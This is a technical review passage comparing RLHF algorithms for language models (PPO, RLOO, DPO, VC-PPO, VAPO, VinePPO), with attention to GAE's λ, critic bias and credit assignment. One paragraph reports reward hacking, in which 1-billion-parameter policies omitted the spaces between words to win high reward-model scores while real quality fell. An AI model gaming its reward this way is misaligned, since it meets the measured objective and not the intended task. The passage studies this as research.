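The results against DPO are mixed. RLOO beat DPO in every test, but its lead on Llama was only 0.3 points with two answers per prompt. REINFORCE with one answer per prompt lost to DPO on both dialogue tests, by 1.1 and 6.6 points.

RLOO also beat RAFT in all six comparisons, and its lead in reward grew when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward. Noise hurts RAFT more because RAFT trains on whichever answer scores higher. Suppose one of two answers is truly better by 1 point, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. The better answer then scores higher only 59.3 percent of the time, so RAFT's average preference for it falls to about 19 percent of what it would be without noise (59.3 minus 40.7). RLOO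 weights both answers by the difference in reward. The noise in that difference averages zero, so it makes RLOO's updates more erratic without changing their average.

### Was the PPO baseline well tuned?

Llama's answers averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO training, about a third of their length after REINFORCE training. In the published version of their paper, Ahmadian and colleagues include answers to a question about why stretching too hard hurts. The PPO model's entire answer was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model's answer began with the same sentence and added two more, on the cause and on how to avoid it.

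GPT-4 was asked which answer was more helpful, so a one-sentence answer was likely to lose. In the Llama results, the win rate rises with answer length at every step from 16.5 tokens to 60.6. Better training may have produced answers that were both longer and better, or GPT-4 may have favored longer answers for their length alone. The table isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The instructions for judging summaries described a good summary as concise, and on that task PPO was only about 3 points behind the one-answer methods.

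The ablations suggest that PPO did poorly mainly because of bootstrapping. PPO becomes vanilla policy gradient when λ is 1 and clipping and the ratio are removed. Removing clipping and the ratio barely changed the reward on Llama, yet vanilla policy gradient's win rate was 20.3 points higher than PPO's on the same model and data. Unless the win rates behaved very differently from the rewards, the PPO in the table must have used a λ below 1, and most of the gap must come from bootstrapping. In that case, setting λ to 1, which the ablation found best, would have closed most of the gap while keeping PPO.

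The gap between PPO and vanilla policy gradient was also largest where training had the fewest batches. Training used 600 batches for the summaries, 393 for the Pythia dialogues, and about 110 larger batches for the Llama dialogues. An initially inaccurate value network has less chance to improve in a short run, and its errors matter more when PPO bootstraps from it. This is a plausible explanation for the larger gap, but the models and datasets also differed.

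Unequal tuning of the learning rate probably does not explain the gap. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT and two for PPO and vanilla policy gradient. They settled on $10^{-6}$ for all four methods, so they did not use the extra value they had tried for RLOO, $2\times10^{-5}$. However, they tried nothing between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO.

### Stronger results with PPO

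In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used a learning rate in that gap, $3\times10^{-6}$, to train Pythia models of three sizes on the same TL;DR data. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model beat the human ones nearly 80 percent of the time. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments with the same base model, PPO won 67.6 percent of its comparisons and RLOO won 77.9 percent. The two papers used different judges, and Huang and colleagues' figure is for the best of several runs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

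The amount of training data also differed. Huang and colleagues' PPO generated a million summaries. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment, PPO generated about 307,000 in 600 batches of 512, while RLOO, with four answers per prompt, generated about 1.2 million. PPO and RLOO thus reached similar win rates when they had similar amounts of data.

Huang and colleagues kept λ at 0.95, so their PPO bootstrapped. But they initialized the value network as a copy of the trained reward model, which could already judge summaries. Ahmadian and colleagues specify the starting weights for the policy and the reward model, but not for the value network.

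PPO still required careful implementation. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, including a fixed reward of −1 for any summary that does not end properly. They also trained each model size with four random seeds, which exposed a problem that a single run could have missed. In two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model, the policy learned to omit the spaces between words. These runs still scored well on the training objective. One had a KL divergence of about 85, which subtracts 4.25 points of reward at $\beta=0.05$, but the reward model's scores were high enough to more than offset this penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries less than 20 percent of the time.

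This is reward over-optimization, in which the policy raises the reward model's score while the text gets worse. The 1-billion-parameter reward model was especially easy to exploit, since its preferences matched GPT-3.5's on only about 40 percent of comparisons. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study the problem, and they evaluated each method at the checkpoint with the highest reward, where over-optimization could easily go unnoticed. GPT-4's verdicts are a partial check because they mostly followed the rewards, but the study did not test whether those verdicts matched human judgments.

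On HH dialogues, too, PPO has done much better in other experiments. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 judged PPO's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers in 57 percent of cases and worse in 22 percent, with the rest ties. Ahmadian and colleagues, using the original Llama, reported a PPO win rate of 32.0 percent. When Xu and colleagues compared PPO directly with DPO, PPO won 42 percent of the time and lost 30 percent, with 28 percent ties.

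Tuning mattered far more for programming than for dialogue. Xu and colleagues started with a batch size of 64 and then made three changes, one on top of the other. They normalized the advantages, enlarged the batch, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen. For dialogue, they scored the answers with a separate reward model that had played no part in training. For programming, they used introductory problems from the APPS collection and counted a problem as solved if one of five attempts passed all tests:

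| Version | Dialogue, reward score | Programming, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On programming, basic PPO cut the starting model's score by more than half, while the fully tuned version raised it. An experimenter who tested only basic PPO would have concluded that PPO doesn't work. On dialogue, even the basic version achieved almost all of the gain, so the lack of these three changes is unlikely to explain PPO's poor dialogue results in *Back to Basics*.

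Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO consistently beats DPO, and their results support this. But PPO did not always improve on supervised training. A 7-billion-parameter code model solved 30.0 percent of the introductory problems before PPO and 29.4 percent after.

They also give a reason to expect trouble from DPO. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contains a single comparison, which ranks the first answer above the second. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though it usually gives an answer that nobody judged. The KL penalty in PPO's objective rules this policy out, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives an answer the reference model never gives.

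This argument applies equally to REINFORCE and RLOO with the same KL penalty, so it supports them over DPO but gives no reason to prefer PPO to them. Xu and colleagues tested neither method, so their results support PPO over DPO but leave open whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

### RLOO from the same starting models

The closest thing to a fair comparison is in Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which describes RLOO runs that used Huang and colleagues' supervised and reward models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained using RLOO with two answers per prompt won 78.7 percent of comparisons on TL;DR, as judged by GPT-4. *Putting RL back in RLHF* describes this win rate as competitive with PPO's, a more modest claim than the ten-point lead in *Back to Basics*.

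Hugging Face reports that RLOO used about 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory than PPO. It ran twice as fast with the 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with the larger one. RLOO removes only one of PPO's four models, but that model is one of the two being trained, and trained models need the most memory. If the two methods produce equally good models, these savings are a strong reason to choose RLOO.

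Hugging Face's runs also complicate the claim that clipping is rare. Clipping removed the gradient for about 3 percent of the data with PPO, but for 20 to 40 percent with RLOO, which computed one ratio for the whole response. Hugging Face attributes the clipping to rounding errors in a 16-bit number format, since taking more gradient steps per batch did not significantly change the share of data clipped. This explanation is consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' claim that the policy moved little between updates. RLOO won 78.7 percent of its comparisons even while clipping removed the gradient for much of its data.

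According to *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), RLOO has since been used to align Llama3-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters as the models in *Back to Basics*. The *RLOO Trainer* page in Hugging Face's TRL documentation still cites *Back to Basics* as the basis for its implementation.

### Comparing more algorithms

*Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a 2024 workshop paper, set out to extend the comparison to more algorithms, with extensive tuning for each. The project grew to seventeen algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs, on tasks that included TL;DR and HH. Rewards came from either a 2-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rules. Five methods were consistently among the best: REINFORCE, GRPO, DPO, a DPO variant called IPO, and best-of-N. Best-of-N generates N answers from the model and outputs the one with the highest reward, without training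 the policy.

REINFORCE was among the best methods and PPO was not, which supports Ahmadian and colleagues' main claim under much heavier tuning than they did. The strong results for DPO and IPO fit less well with their view that REINFORCE-style methods are better than both PPO and DPO.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) points out that the seventeen-algorithm benchmark used only one model size. In the paper's own experiments, the ranking of algorithms changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. All the models in *Back to Basics* had about 7 billion, so its ranking might also change at other sizes.

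## Bootstrapping: replacing the observed reward with a prediction

PPO uses its value network both as a baseline and to provide bootstrap targets, which are predictions that replace part of the observed reward. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) lists these two uses separately. A bad baseline only makes the gradient noisier, but a bad bootstrap target also changes the gradient's average, because the prediction is made after the token in question and depends on it.

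The λ parameter of GAE controls how much the advantage estimate relies on bootstrapping. At λ = 1, the value network serves only as a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues tested four values of λ on short dialogues in 2024, and λ = 1 did best. The choice of λ matters far more when answers are thousands of tokens long.

### How the final reward fades

Suppose that the only reward, $R$, comes after the last token, $T$, and that there is no discount. The one-step errors that GAE adds up are then

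$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \delta_T=R-V(s_T)$$

Only the last error contains the reward, and GAE multiplies it by λ once for every step back. For a token $n$ steps before the last one, collecting the terms gives

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^n R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

The weights on the reward and the later predictions add up to 1, so any weight taken off the reward goes to the predictions. The last term is the baseline.

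In a very short answer this hardly matters. In the earlier three-token example with a value network, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 changes the advantages from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.57, 0.495 and 0.1. In a long answer the reward all but disappears. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps from the end receives 0.6 percent of it:

| λ | Share of the reward 100 tokens from the end | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
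| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a walking robot, a window of about 20 steps still contains plenty of real rewards. For a language model, it usually contains none.

This fading does no harm if the critic's predictions are exact. A mistake in the third line of a proof would lower the next prediction, so the token responsible would get a negative advantage even without the final reward. The fading is harmful when the critic is wrong, and a low λ can also keep the critic wrong for longer. Many implementations train the critic toward $\hat A_t+V(s_t)$, which is the formula above without its baseline. At λ = 0.95, this target uses predictions about 20 tokens ahead on average, so the critic's early predictions are trained mostly to match its own later ones. If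 the network learned each position separately, information about the reward would move back roughly 20 tokens per round of training and would need about 400 rounds to cross an answer of 8,000 tokens.

### Value-Calibrated PPO

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance studied PPO on long reasoning in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They began with two practices from RLHF, setting λ to 0.95 and starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. They first fine-tuned their policy, Qwen2.5-32B, on a few dozen examples to teach it the answer format. During PPO, a program gave +1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and −1 for a wrong one. As soon as PPO training began, the answers became shorter and accuracy fell on AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students.

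Yuan and colleagues concluded that using the reward model as a value network biased the language model toward short answers. The reward model had learned to score complete answers, so it gave low scores to unfinished ones. Its predictions therefore rose as an answer went on, even if the answer was heading for failure. GAE adds up these apparent gains, so early tokens got advantages that were too high, which led to the bias.

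Their explanation seems to lack a step. If every next token got the same undeserved bonus, the bonus would act like a baseline and have no effect on average. The error can shorten answers only if it favors some tokens over others, most likely those that make the text look closer to completion. Suppose the critic predicts −0.6 for a half-finished solution. A token that begins the final answer might raise the prediction to −0.2, while a token that begins a check of the work leaves it at −0.6. With heavy bootstrapping, the advantage is about 0.4 for beginning the answer and about 0 for checking, even if checking leads to more correct answers. At λ = 1, the predictions made after these tokens drop out of the advantage.

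Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes to PPO. The first, value pretraining, holds the policy fixed while the value network learns to predict the observed rewards of the policy's answers. The second, "decoupled GAE", uses λ = 1 for the value network's training target but keeps a lower λ for the policy.

Yuan and colleagues report that the two changes raised AIME accuracy from 5.6 to 49.0 percent, but the first figure comes from a context of about 8,000 tokens and the second from one of about 16,000. At the shorter limit, VC-PPO still raised accuracy to 41.9 percent. GRPO reached 35.8 percent at the shorter limit and 38.9 percent at the longer one.

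They also varied the policy's λ at the shorter limit, with a pretrained value network and λ = 1 for the critic:

| Policy's λ | AIME | GPQA (science questions) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

Every tested λ below 1 scored 5 to 12 points higher on AIME than λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, almost none of the final reward reaches the early part of a long answer, so the policy must have learned a good deal from the critic's predictions. However, Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also favor a lower λ because it speeds up learning, so longer training might narrow the gap.

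The other ablations are less informative. A version "without decoupled GAE" scored 29.4 percent on AIME and 46.9 on GPQA, the same as the version with λ = 1 for the policy, though their Codeforces scores differ (9.9 and 8.4). It was probably a run with both λs at 1. If so, no experiment tests a pretrained critic that keeps learning from targets with λ = 0.95. Yuan and colleagues also describe removing only value pretraining, but they give no score for it. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. They suspect that the value network overfits beyond 100 pretraining steps, but with so few AIME problems, a five-point drop could also be chance.

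### Does any value function work with λ below 1?

Yuan and colleagues also claim that the policy can use an arbitrary value function with any λ without additional bias. In their proof, they write the advantage as a mixture of partly observed, partly predicted returns, minus $V(s_t)$. They then remove $V(s_t)$, which is valid because it is a baseline. But the remaining returns contain $V(s_{t+1})$, $V(s_{t+2})$ and so on, and those states all include the token just chosen. Schulman and colleagues had explained in 2015 that only the $-V(s_t)$ term is harmless. The claim therefore holds only if λ = 1 or the value function is exact.

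A small example shows how bad the bias can get. The model chooses between tokens A and B, and the reward arrives 100 tokens later. A always leads to a reward of 1 and B to a reward of 0. The critic has them the wrong way round, predicting 0.2 at every step after A and 0.6 at every step after B. Before the choice it predicts 0.5. At λ = 0.95, the advantages are

$$\hat A(\text{A})=0.006\times1+0.994\times0.2-0.5\approx-0.30$$

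$$\hat A(\text{B})=0.006\times0+0.994\times0.6-0.5\approx0.10$$

Training makes the wrong token more likely, and collecting more data doesn't help. At λ = 1, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, whatever the critic predicts after the choice. λ = 0.95 would still favor A if the reward arrived within 24 tokens.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for full PPO. In its bound on how well the policy converges, the critic's error enters through a factor that, without a discount, equals $1-\lambda^{H-1}$ for an answer of $H$ tokens. This is the weight that GAE puts on later predictions at the first token. It is zero at λ = 1 and above 0.99 for a 100-token answer at λ = 0.95. The theorem assumes that the critic can represent the true value function, which may not hold for a neural network.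 *SeeUPO* (2026) gives a related bound in which the advantage's bias grows in proportion to the critic's largest error.

The mistake in the proof does not invalidate VC-PPO's results, because value pretraining and training on observed rewards both make the critic more accurate. But the method relies on that accuracy.

### Matching λ to the length of the answer

A fixed λ looks the same number of tokens ahead in a short answer as in a long one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up to VC-PPO, kept value pretraining and λ = 1 for the critic but made the policy's λ depend on the answer's length $l$:

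$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l},\qquad \alpha=0.05$$

The average look-ahead is then $\alpha l$, or 5 percent of the answer. This gives λ = 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. (Below 20 tokens λ would be negative, but reasoning answers are rarely that short.)

Since $(1-1/(\alpha l))^l$ is close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$, the first token's share of the final reward is nearly the same at every length. With $\alpha=0.05$ that share is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, so almost none of the reward reaches the first token under VAPO either, though it reaches much further back than before. In a 10,000-token answer, a token 500 steps from the end gets over a third of the reward, compared with less than a hundred-billionth at λ = 0.95.

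Yue, Yuan and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model and removed one component at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 to 61, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance. Removing any one of VAPO's four other components lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the full method scored only 55 points higher than ordinary PPO. The components evidently depend on one another, so the drops don't measure their separate contributions.

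Without value pretraining, training collapsed much as ordinary PPO did, even though the critic was learning from observed rewards. Learning from the right target apparently did not correct the reward model's predictions before the policy learned from them. The 33 percent result without decoupled GAE also helps fill the gap in the VC-PPO ablations. *VAPO* attributes the drop to the reward decaying as it is passed back to earlier tokens, which implies that the critic's λ was below 1 in this run.

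None of the versions used λ = 1 for the policy. The 15-point gain from length-adaptive λ therefore shows that a longer look-ahead beats a shorter one, but not that bootstrapping beats relying on the observed reward.

### PPO without bootstrapping

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, avoided the problem instead of repairing the critic. They ran plain PPO with λ = 1, no discount and no KL penalty. They skipped value pretraining and started the value network's output layer with random weights. Their model, also built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024, close to VC-PPO's 48.8, though the training data differed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe had reached 47.0 percent on the same base model with ten times as many training steps.

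Hu and colleagues also compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable. We would expect this from an untrained critic, whose errors only add noise at λ = 1 but bias the policy's updates at 0.95. Their setup also tolerated noise well because each update averaged over 8,192 answers, 64 for each of 128 prompts.

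*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar comparison on the MATH problem set, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO was considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but nearly as good at λ = 1. Most of the gap at the default setting therefore came from the choice of λ rather than from PPO itself.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists 0.95 as the standard value for language models, on the grounds that it relies mostly on the value function but uses actual returns to correct for distant effects. Contrary to that rationale, when the only reward comes at the end, this setting relies on the critic for distant effects.

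Some evidence favors bootstrapping. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO was stable with λ below 1 on eight problems and unstable with λ = 1 on four others. Because the problems differed, λ may not explain the difference in stability. In one of the unstable runs, the return grew exponentially. With no discount and a single bounded reward, the return at λ = 1 equals that reward, so it cannot grow exponentially. The growth probably had another cause, such as a per-token penalty or a numerical error.

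### What remains of the case for λ below 1

Experiments from 2026 suggest that bootstrapping can still help the policy if the critic is sound and λ is very close to 1. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a working method should solve nearly all of them. With a modified clipping rule, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99.

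They then made 0.99 work by improving the critic. All the rewards lay between 0 and 1, but the critic's predictions had gone far outside that range, so they restricted the predictions to it. They also trained the critic on observed rewards, as VC-PPO does. With the old target, the critic had seemed excellent because its explained variance, a standard measure of fit, quickly approached 1, yet the policy remained unstable. That target consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which are easy to match even when they are wrong.

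After making these repairs and no longer rescaling the advantages in each batch, Qi and colleagues compared three settings of λ for the policy. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped after an early peak. With λ = 1, the policy avoided the drop but learned more slowly. VAPO's formula with $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best balance. The drop at 0.99 isn't clear evidence of bias, because it may be ordinary overfitting to a small set of problems, which faster learning would bring on sooner.

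Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in all their main experiments, then tried λ = 0.999888 on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. They chose this value so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would receive 40 percent of the reward. The change raised the reward significantly, both with an ordinary value network and with one given the correct answer, though they ran only two seeds per setting on a 4-billion-parameter model. They also rightly point out that earlier work often compared λ = 1 only with values so low that the final reward vanished.

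A value in this range has also worked at large scale. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that helped train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model. The method uses λ = 1 for the critic and VAPO's formula with $\alpha=1.5$ for the policy. When an agent calls tools, GAE skips from the last token of one action to the first token of the next, so the reward signal doesn't decay over a long web page in between. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, the method solved 29.8 percent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 27.0 percent for GRPO with the same clipping. Hou and colleagues did not vary λ, so its contribution is unknown.

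An idealized calculation shows how much noise each setting could remove. With an exact critic, the one-step errors are uncorrelated, and at λ = 1 their variances add up to the full variance of the advantage. A lower λ multiplies the variance of the error $k$ steps ahead by $\lambda^{2k}$. If it becomes clear at an even pace whether an 8,000-token answer will succeed, the first token's advantage looks like this:

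| Policy's λ | Value at 8,000 tokens | First token's share of the reward | Variance, compared with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bootstrapping | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Hou and colleagues, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.99992 | 51% | 55% |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | 0.99989 | 41% | 47% |
| Qi and colleagues, $\alpha=0.4$ | 0.99969 | 8% | 20% |
| *VAPO*, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0.9975 | 0.0000002% | 2.5% |
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.95 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

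The lower settings should give far less noise, but they make the training signal for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. This can work only if the critic ranks alternative next steps correctly, which is harder than predicting whether an answer will succeed. The ByteDance results suggest that a well-pretrained critic is sometimes good enough.

The settings closest to 1 reduce variance less, but also risk less bias. With $\alpha=1.5$, the variance at the first token falls by nearly half, about as much as from doubling the number of answers, and it falls less at later tokens. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, which already averaged over 8,192 answers per update, that is probably not worth any risk of bias. Hou and colleagues had more to gain from bootstrapping, because they averaged over 128 answers, one for each prompt, and generating more takes a lot of compute when each can run to 128,000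 tokens.

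## Value networks as a way to assign credit

A critic used only as a baseline (λ = 1) can't bias the gradient, but it usually requires training a second network as large as the policy. Averaging the rewards of other answers to the same prompt gives a baseline without a second network. A critic may still have an advantage because its baseline can change within an answer, which helps with credit assignment, the problem of separating the steps that decided the outcome from the steps that didn't. Whether a critic is worth training depends on how much noise good credit assignment could remove and how much of that noise real critics remove.

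### One wrong step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) gives an example in which one step ruins a solution. The problem defines $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. Since $f(x)=4$ when $x=3.5$, the correct answer is −9. The model correctly restates the definition, but in its second step it sets out to evaluate $f(x)$ at $x=4$ instead of solving $f(x)=4$, and it ends up answering −15. The second step lowers the chance of success by 0.6, to zero, and the later steps don't change it.

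Suppose that the chance of success was also 0.6 at the prompt. A trainer could then assign blame in three ways:

- With the prompt's success rate as the baseline, every step gets −0.6.
- With an exact critic as the baseline, the first two steps get −0.6 and the later ones get 0.
- With the change in value across each step as the advantage, only the second step gets −0.6.

All three have the same expected gradient. The harmless first step also appears in successful answers, where the prompt baseline gives it +0.4. Since 60 percent of answers succeed, its credit and blame cancel out on average. Better credit assignment therefore reduces the number of samples needed without changing the objective.

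An idealized case indicates how many samples a value network could save. Suppose an answer has ten steps, the uncertainty about the final reward shrinks by the same amount at each step, and the reward has a variance of 1. With the prompt's exact success rate as the baseline, the mean squared advantage is also 1. Using an exact critic as the baseline lowers it to 0.55, which helps about as much as sampling slightly less than twice as many answers. Using the exact change in value across each step lowers it to 0.10. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from comparing values before and after a step, which is safe only if those values are right on average.

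### Sampling the value instead of predicting it

VinePPO gets such values without a critic. It feeds a partial answer back into the model, samples $K$ fresh continuations, and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is a continuation from the partial answer $s_t$, and after the last step the actual reward replaces $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. The formula has the same form as bootstrapping with λ = 0, but it adds no bias because each $\hat V$ is an average of real outcomes under the current policy. TRPO's "vine" variant used the same idea, but it required returning to an intermediate state, which few of the usual environments allowed.

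Kazemnejad and colleagues split solutions into steps at line breaks and punctuation, and gave all the tokens in a step the same advantage. They used nine continuations per step. In the ten-step example, the noise from sampling adds $1/K$ to the mean squared advantage:

| Source of the advantage | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|
| Reward minus the mean of seven other answers | 1.14 |
| Reward minus an exact critic's prediction | 0.55 |
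| Change in sampled value, 1 continuation | 1.10 |
| Change in sampled value, 3 continuations | 0.43 |
| Change in sampled value, 9 continuations | 0.21 |
| Change in exact value | 0.10 |

Accuracy in the experiments rose as $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9, which fits this pattern. The experiments used two models specialized in mathematics, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on the MATH and GSM8K problem sets. Every method trained on the same number of answers, not counting VinePPO's continuations. VinePPO beat PPO, RLOO and GRPO with both models on both datasets, by more on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. PPO scored 42.8 percent on MATH with DeepSeekMath.

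Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution needs about 90 of them, which together contain as much text as 50 full solutions. On MATH, an average VinePPO training step took 380 seconds with the smaller model, compared with 80 for PPO, and 583 seconds with the larger model, compared with 312 for PPO. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, because it needed 9 times fewer steps with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. Kazemnejad and colleagues report speedups of 3.0 and 1.51 times, respectively. The figure for the larger model agrees with the average step times, but for the smaller model those averages imply a speedup of only about 1.9 times.

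The VinePPO paper attributes the improvement over PPO to more accurate values, which it describes as the only difference between the two methods. But its PPO baseline used λ = 1, the best setting in the paper's search, so PPO's advantage was the reward minus the critic's prediction, while VinePPO's was the difference between two value estimates. According to the table, PPO's advantage would have had more than twice as much noise as VinePPO's even with an exact critic. PPO couldn't safely have used the difference between two values, though, because its critic was far from exact.

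The computation required also grows quickly with answer length. Answers in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. If a new step begins every 50 tokens, a 1,000-token answer needs continuations totaling about 90 times its length, and a 10,000-token answer needs about 900 times its length. At that length, a critic that makes one pass over the answer becomes attractive again if its predictions are good enough.

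### What critics can and cannot rank

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic against estimates of the true values, made from 256 continuations per step. The critic explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance, which is good by this common measure, but for most of training it was hardly better than chance at picking the best of five next steps sampled from the same point. Its errors also grew as solutions went on. The researchers suspect it had memorized how typical solutions begin and failed on the more varied later steps.

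A critic can explain most of the variance and still rank steps badly, because much of the variance comes from differences in problem difficulty. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a 4-billion-parameter critic separated successful answers from failed ones, both across all problems and among attempts at the same problem. The measure was AUC, the probability that the critic scores a random successful answer above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Across all problems, the AUC was already 0.958 after 256 tokens. Among attempts at the same problem, it started near chance and rose to 0.60 after 1,024 tokens and 0.84 after 4,096.

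Recognizing hard problems adds little to a group mean, which measures difficulty directly. A critic is worth training only if it can also judge the attempt in progress, and early in an answer this one could barely do so. The later figure of 0.84 is much better than the near-chance result for PPO's critic, although each critic was trained on roughly half a million answers. But the 0.84 came from an easier test, which compared two long attempts at the same problem that may have gone in quite different directions. PPO's critic was tested on single steps, most of which barely change the chance of success.

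### Giving the critic more information

Prediction can be hard for a critic. In Sudoku, for example, it has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be completed. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore gave the critic information that the policy did not have, such as the finished grid. Robotics researchers had already given critics a simulator's full state while the policy received only camera images.

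As with other baselines, the expected gradient stays the same if λ = 1 and the critic's extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A fixed reference solution meets this condition, as do the other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but the answer's own later tokens, test results and reward do not. A critic given that reward as input could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

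Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task. Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output from its input, or finds an input that would produce a given output. In the Sudoku task, the model fills in one cell per turn. The methods finished in this order, by training reward:

| Task | Critic's extra information | Best to worst |
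|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, 1 answer per prompt | Correct answer | Informed critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym, 8 answers | Correct answer | Informed critic, ordinary critic, group mean |
| CodeIO, 4 answers | The other 3 answers and their rewards | Informed critic, group mean, ordinary critic |
| Sudoku, 4 answers | Solved grid | Informed critic, group mean, ordinary critic |

The informed critic performed best every time. Its lead over the ordinary critic was smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight answers and largest on Sudoku, in line with the gap in how much variance the two critics explained. The CodeIO result is the most widely useful, because other answers are available for any task that uses groups. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, while the informed critic did better than the group mean and kept extending its lead.

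The ordinary critic may have done badly partly because it trained for only 20 updates before the policy began to learn. On the other hand, each run with a critic used two more eight-processor machines than the group-mean run: four instead of two on Reasoning Gym, five instead of three on CodeIO, and six instead of four on Sudoku. On Reasoning Gym, the group-mean method could have generated roughly twice as many answers with the extra machines. In the idealized case above, doubling the number of answers helps about as much as an exact critic can at λ = 1. The results are good evidence that extra information improves a critic, but weaker evidence that a critic is the best use of the hardware.

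### Mixing the two baselines

A critic is least reliable at the start of training, when a group mean already works. TETHER, also from Venkatraman and colleagues, mixes the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$ with the critic's prediction $V_{i,t}$ at token $t$:

$$b_{i,t}=(1-\rho)\,b_i+\rho\,V_{i,t}$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, the trainer finds the value of $\rho$ that would have best predicted the rewards and moves the running average of $\rho$ slightly toward that value. The new weight applies only to the next batch, because otherwise an answer's own reward would influence its baseline.

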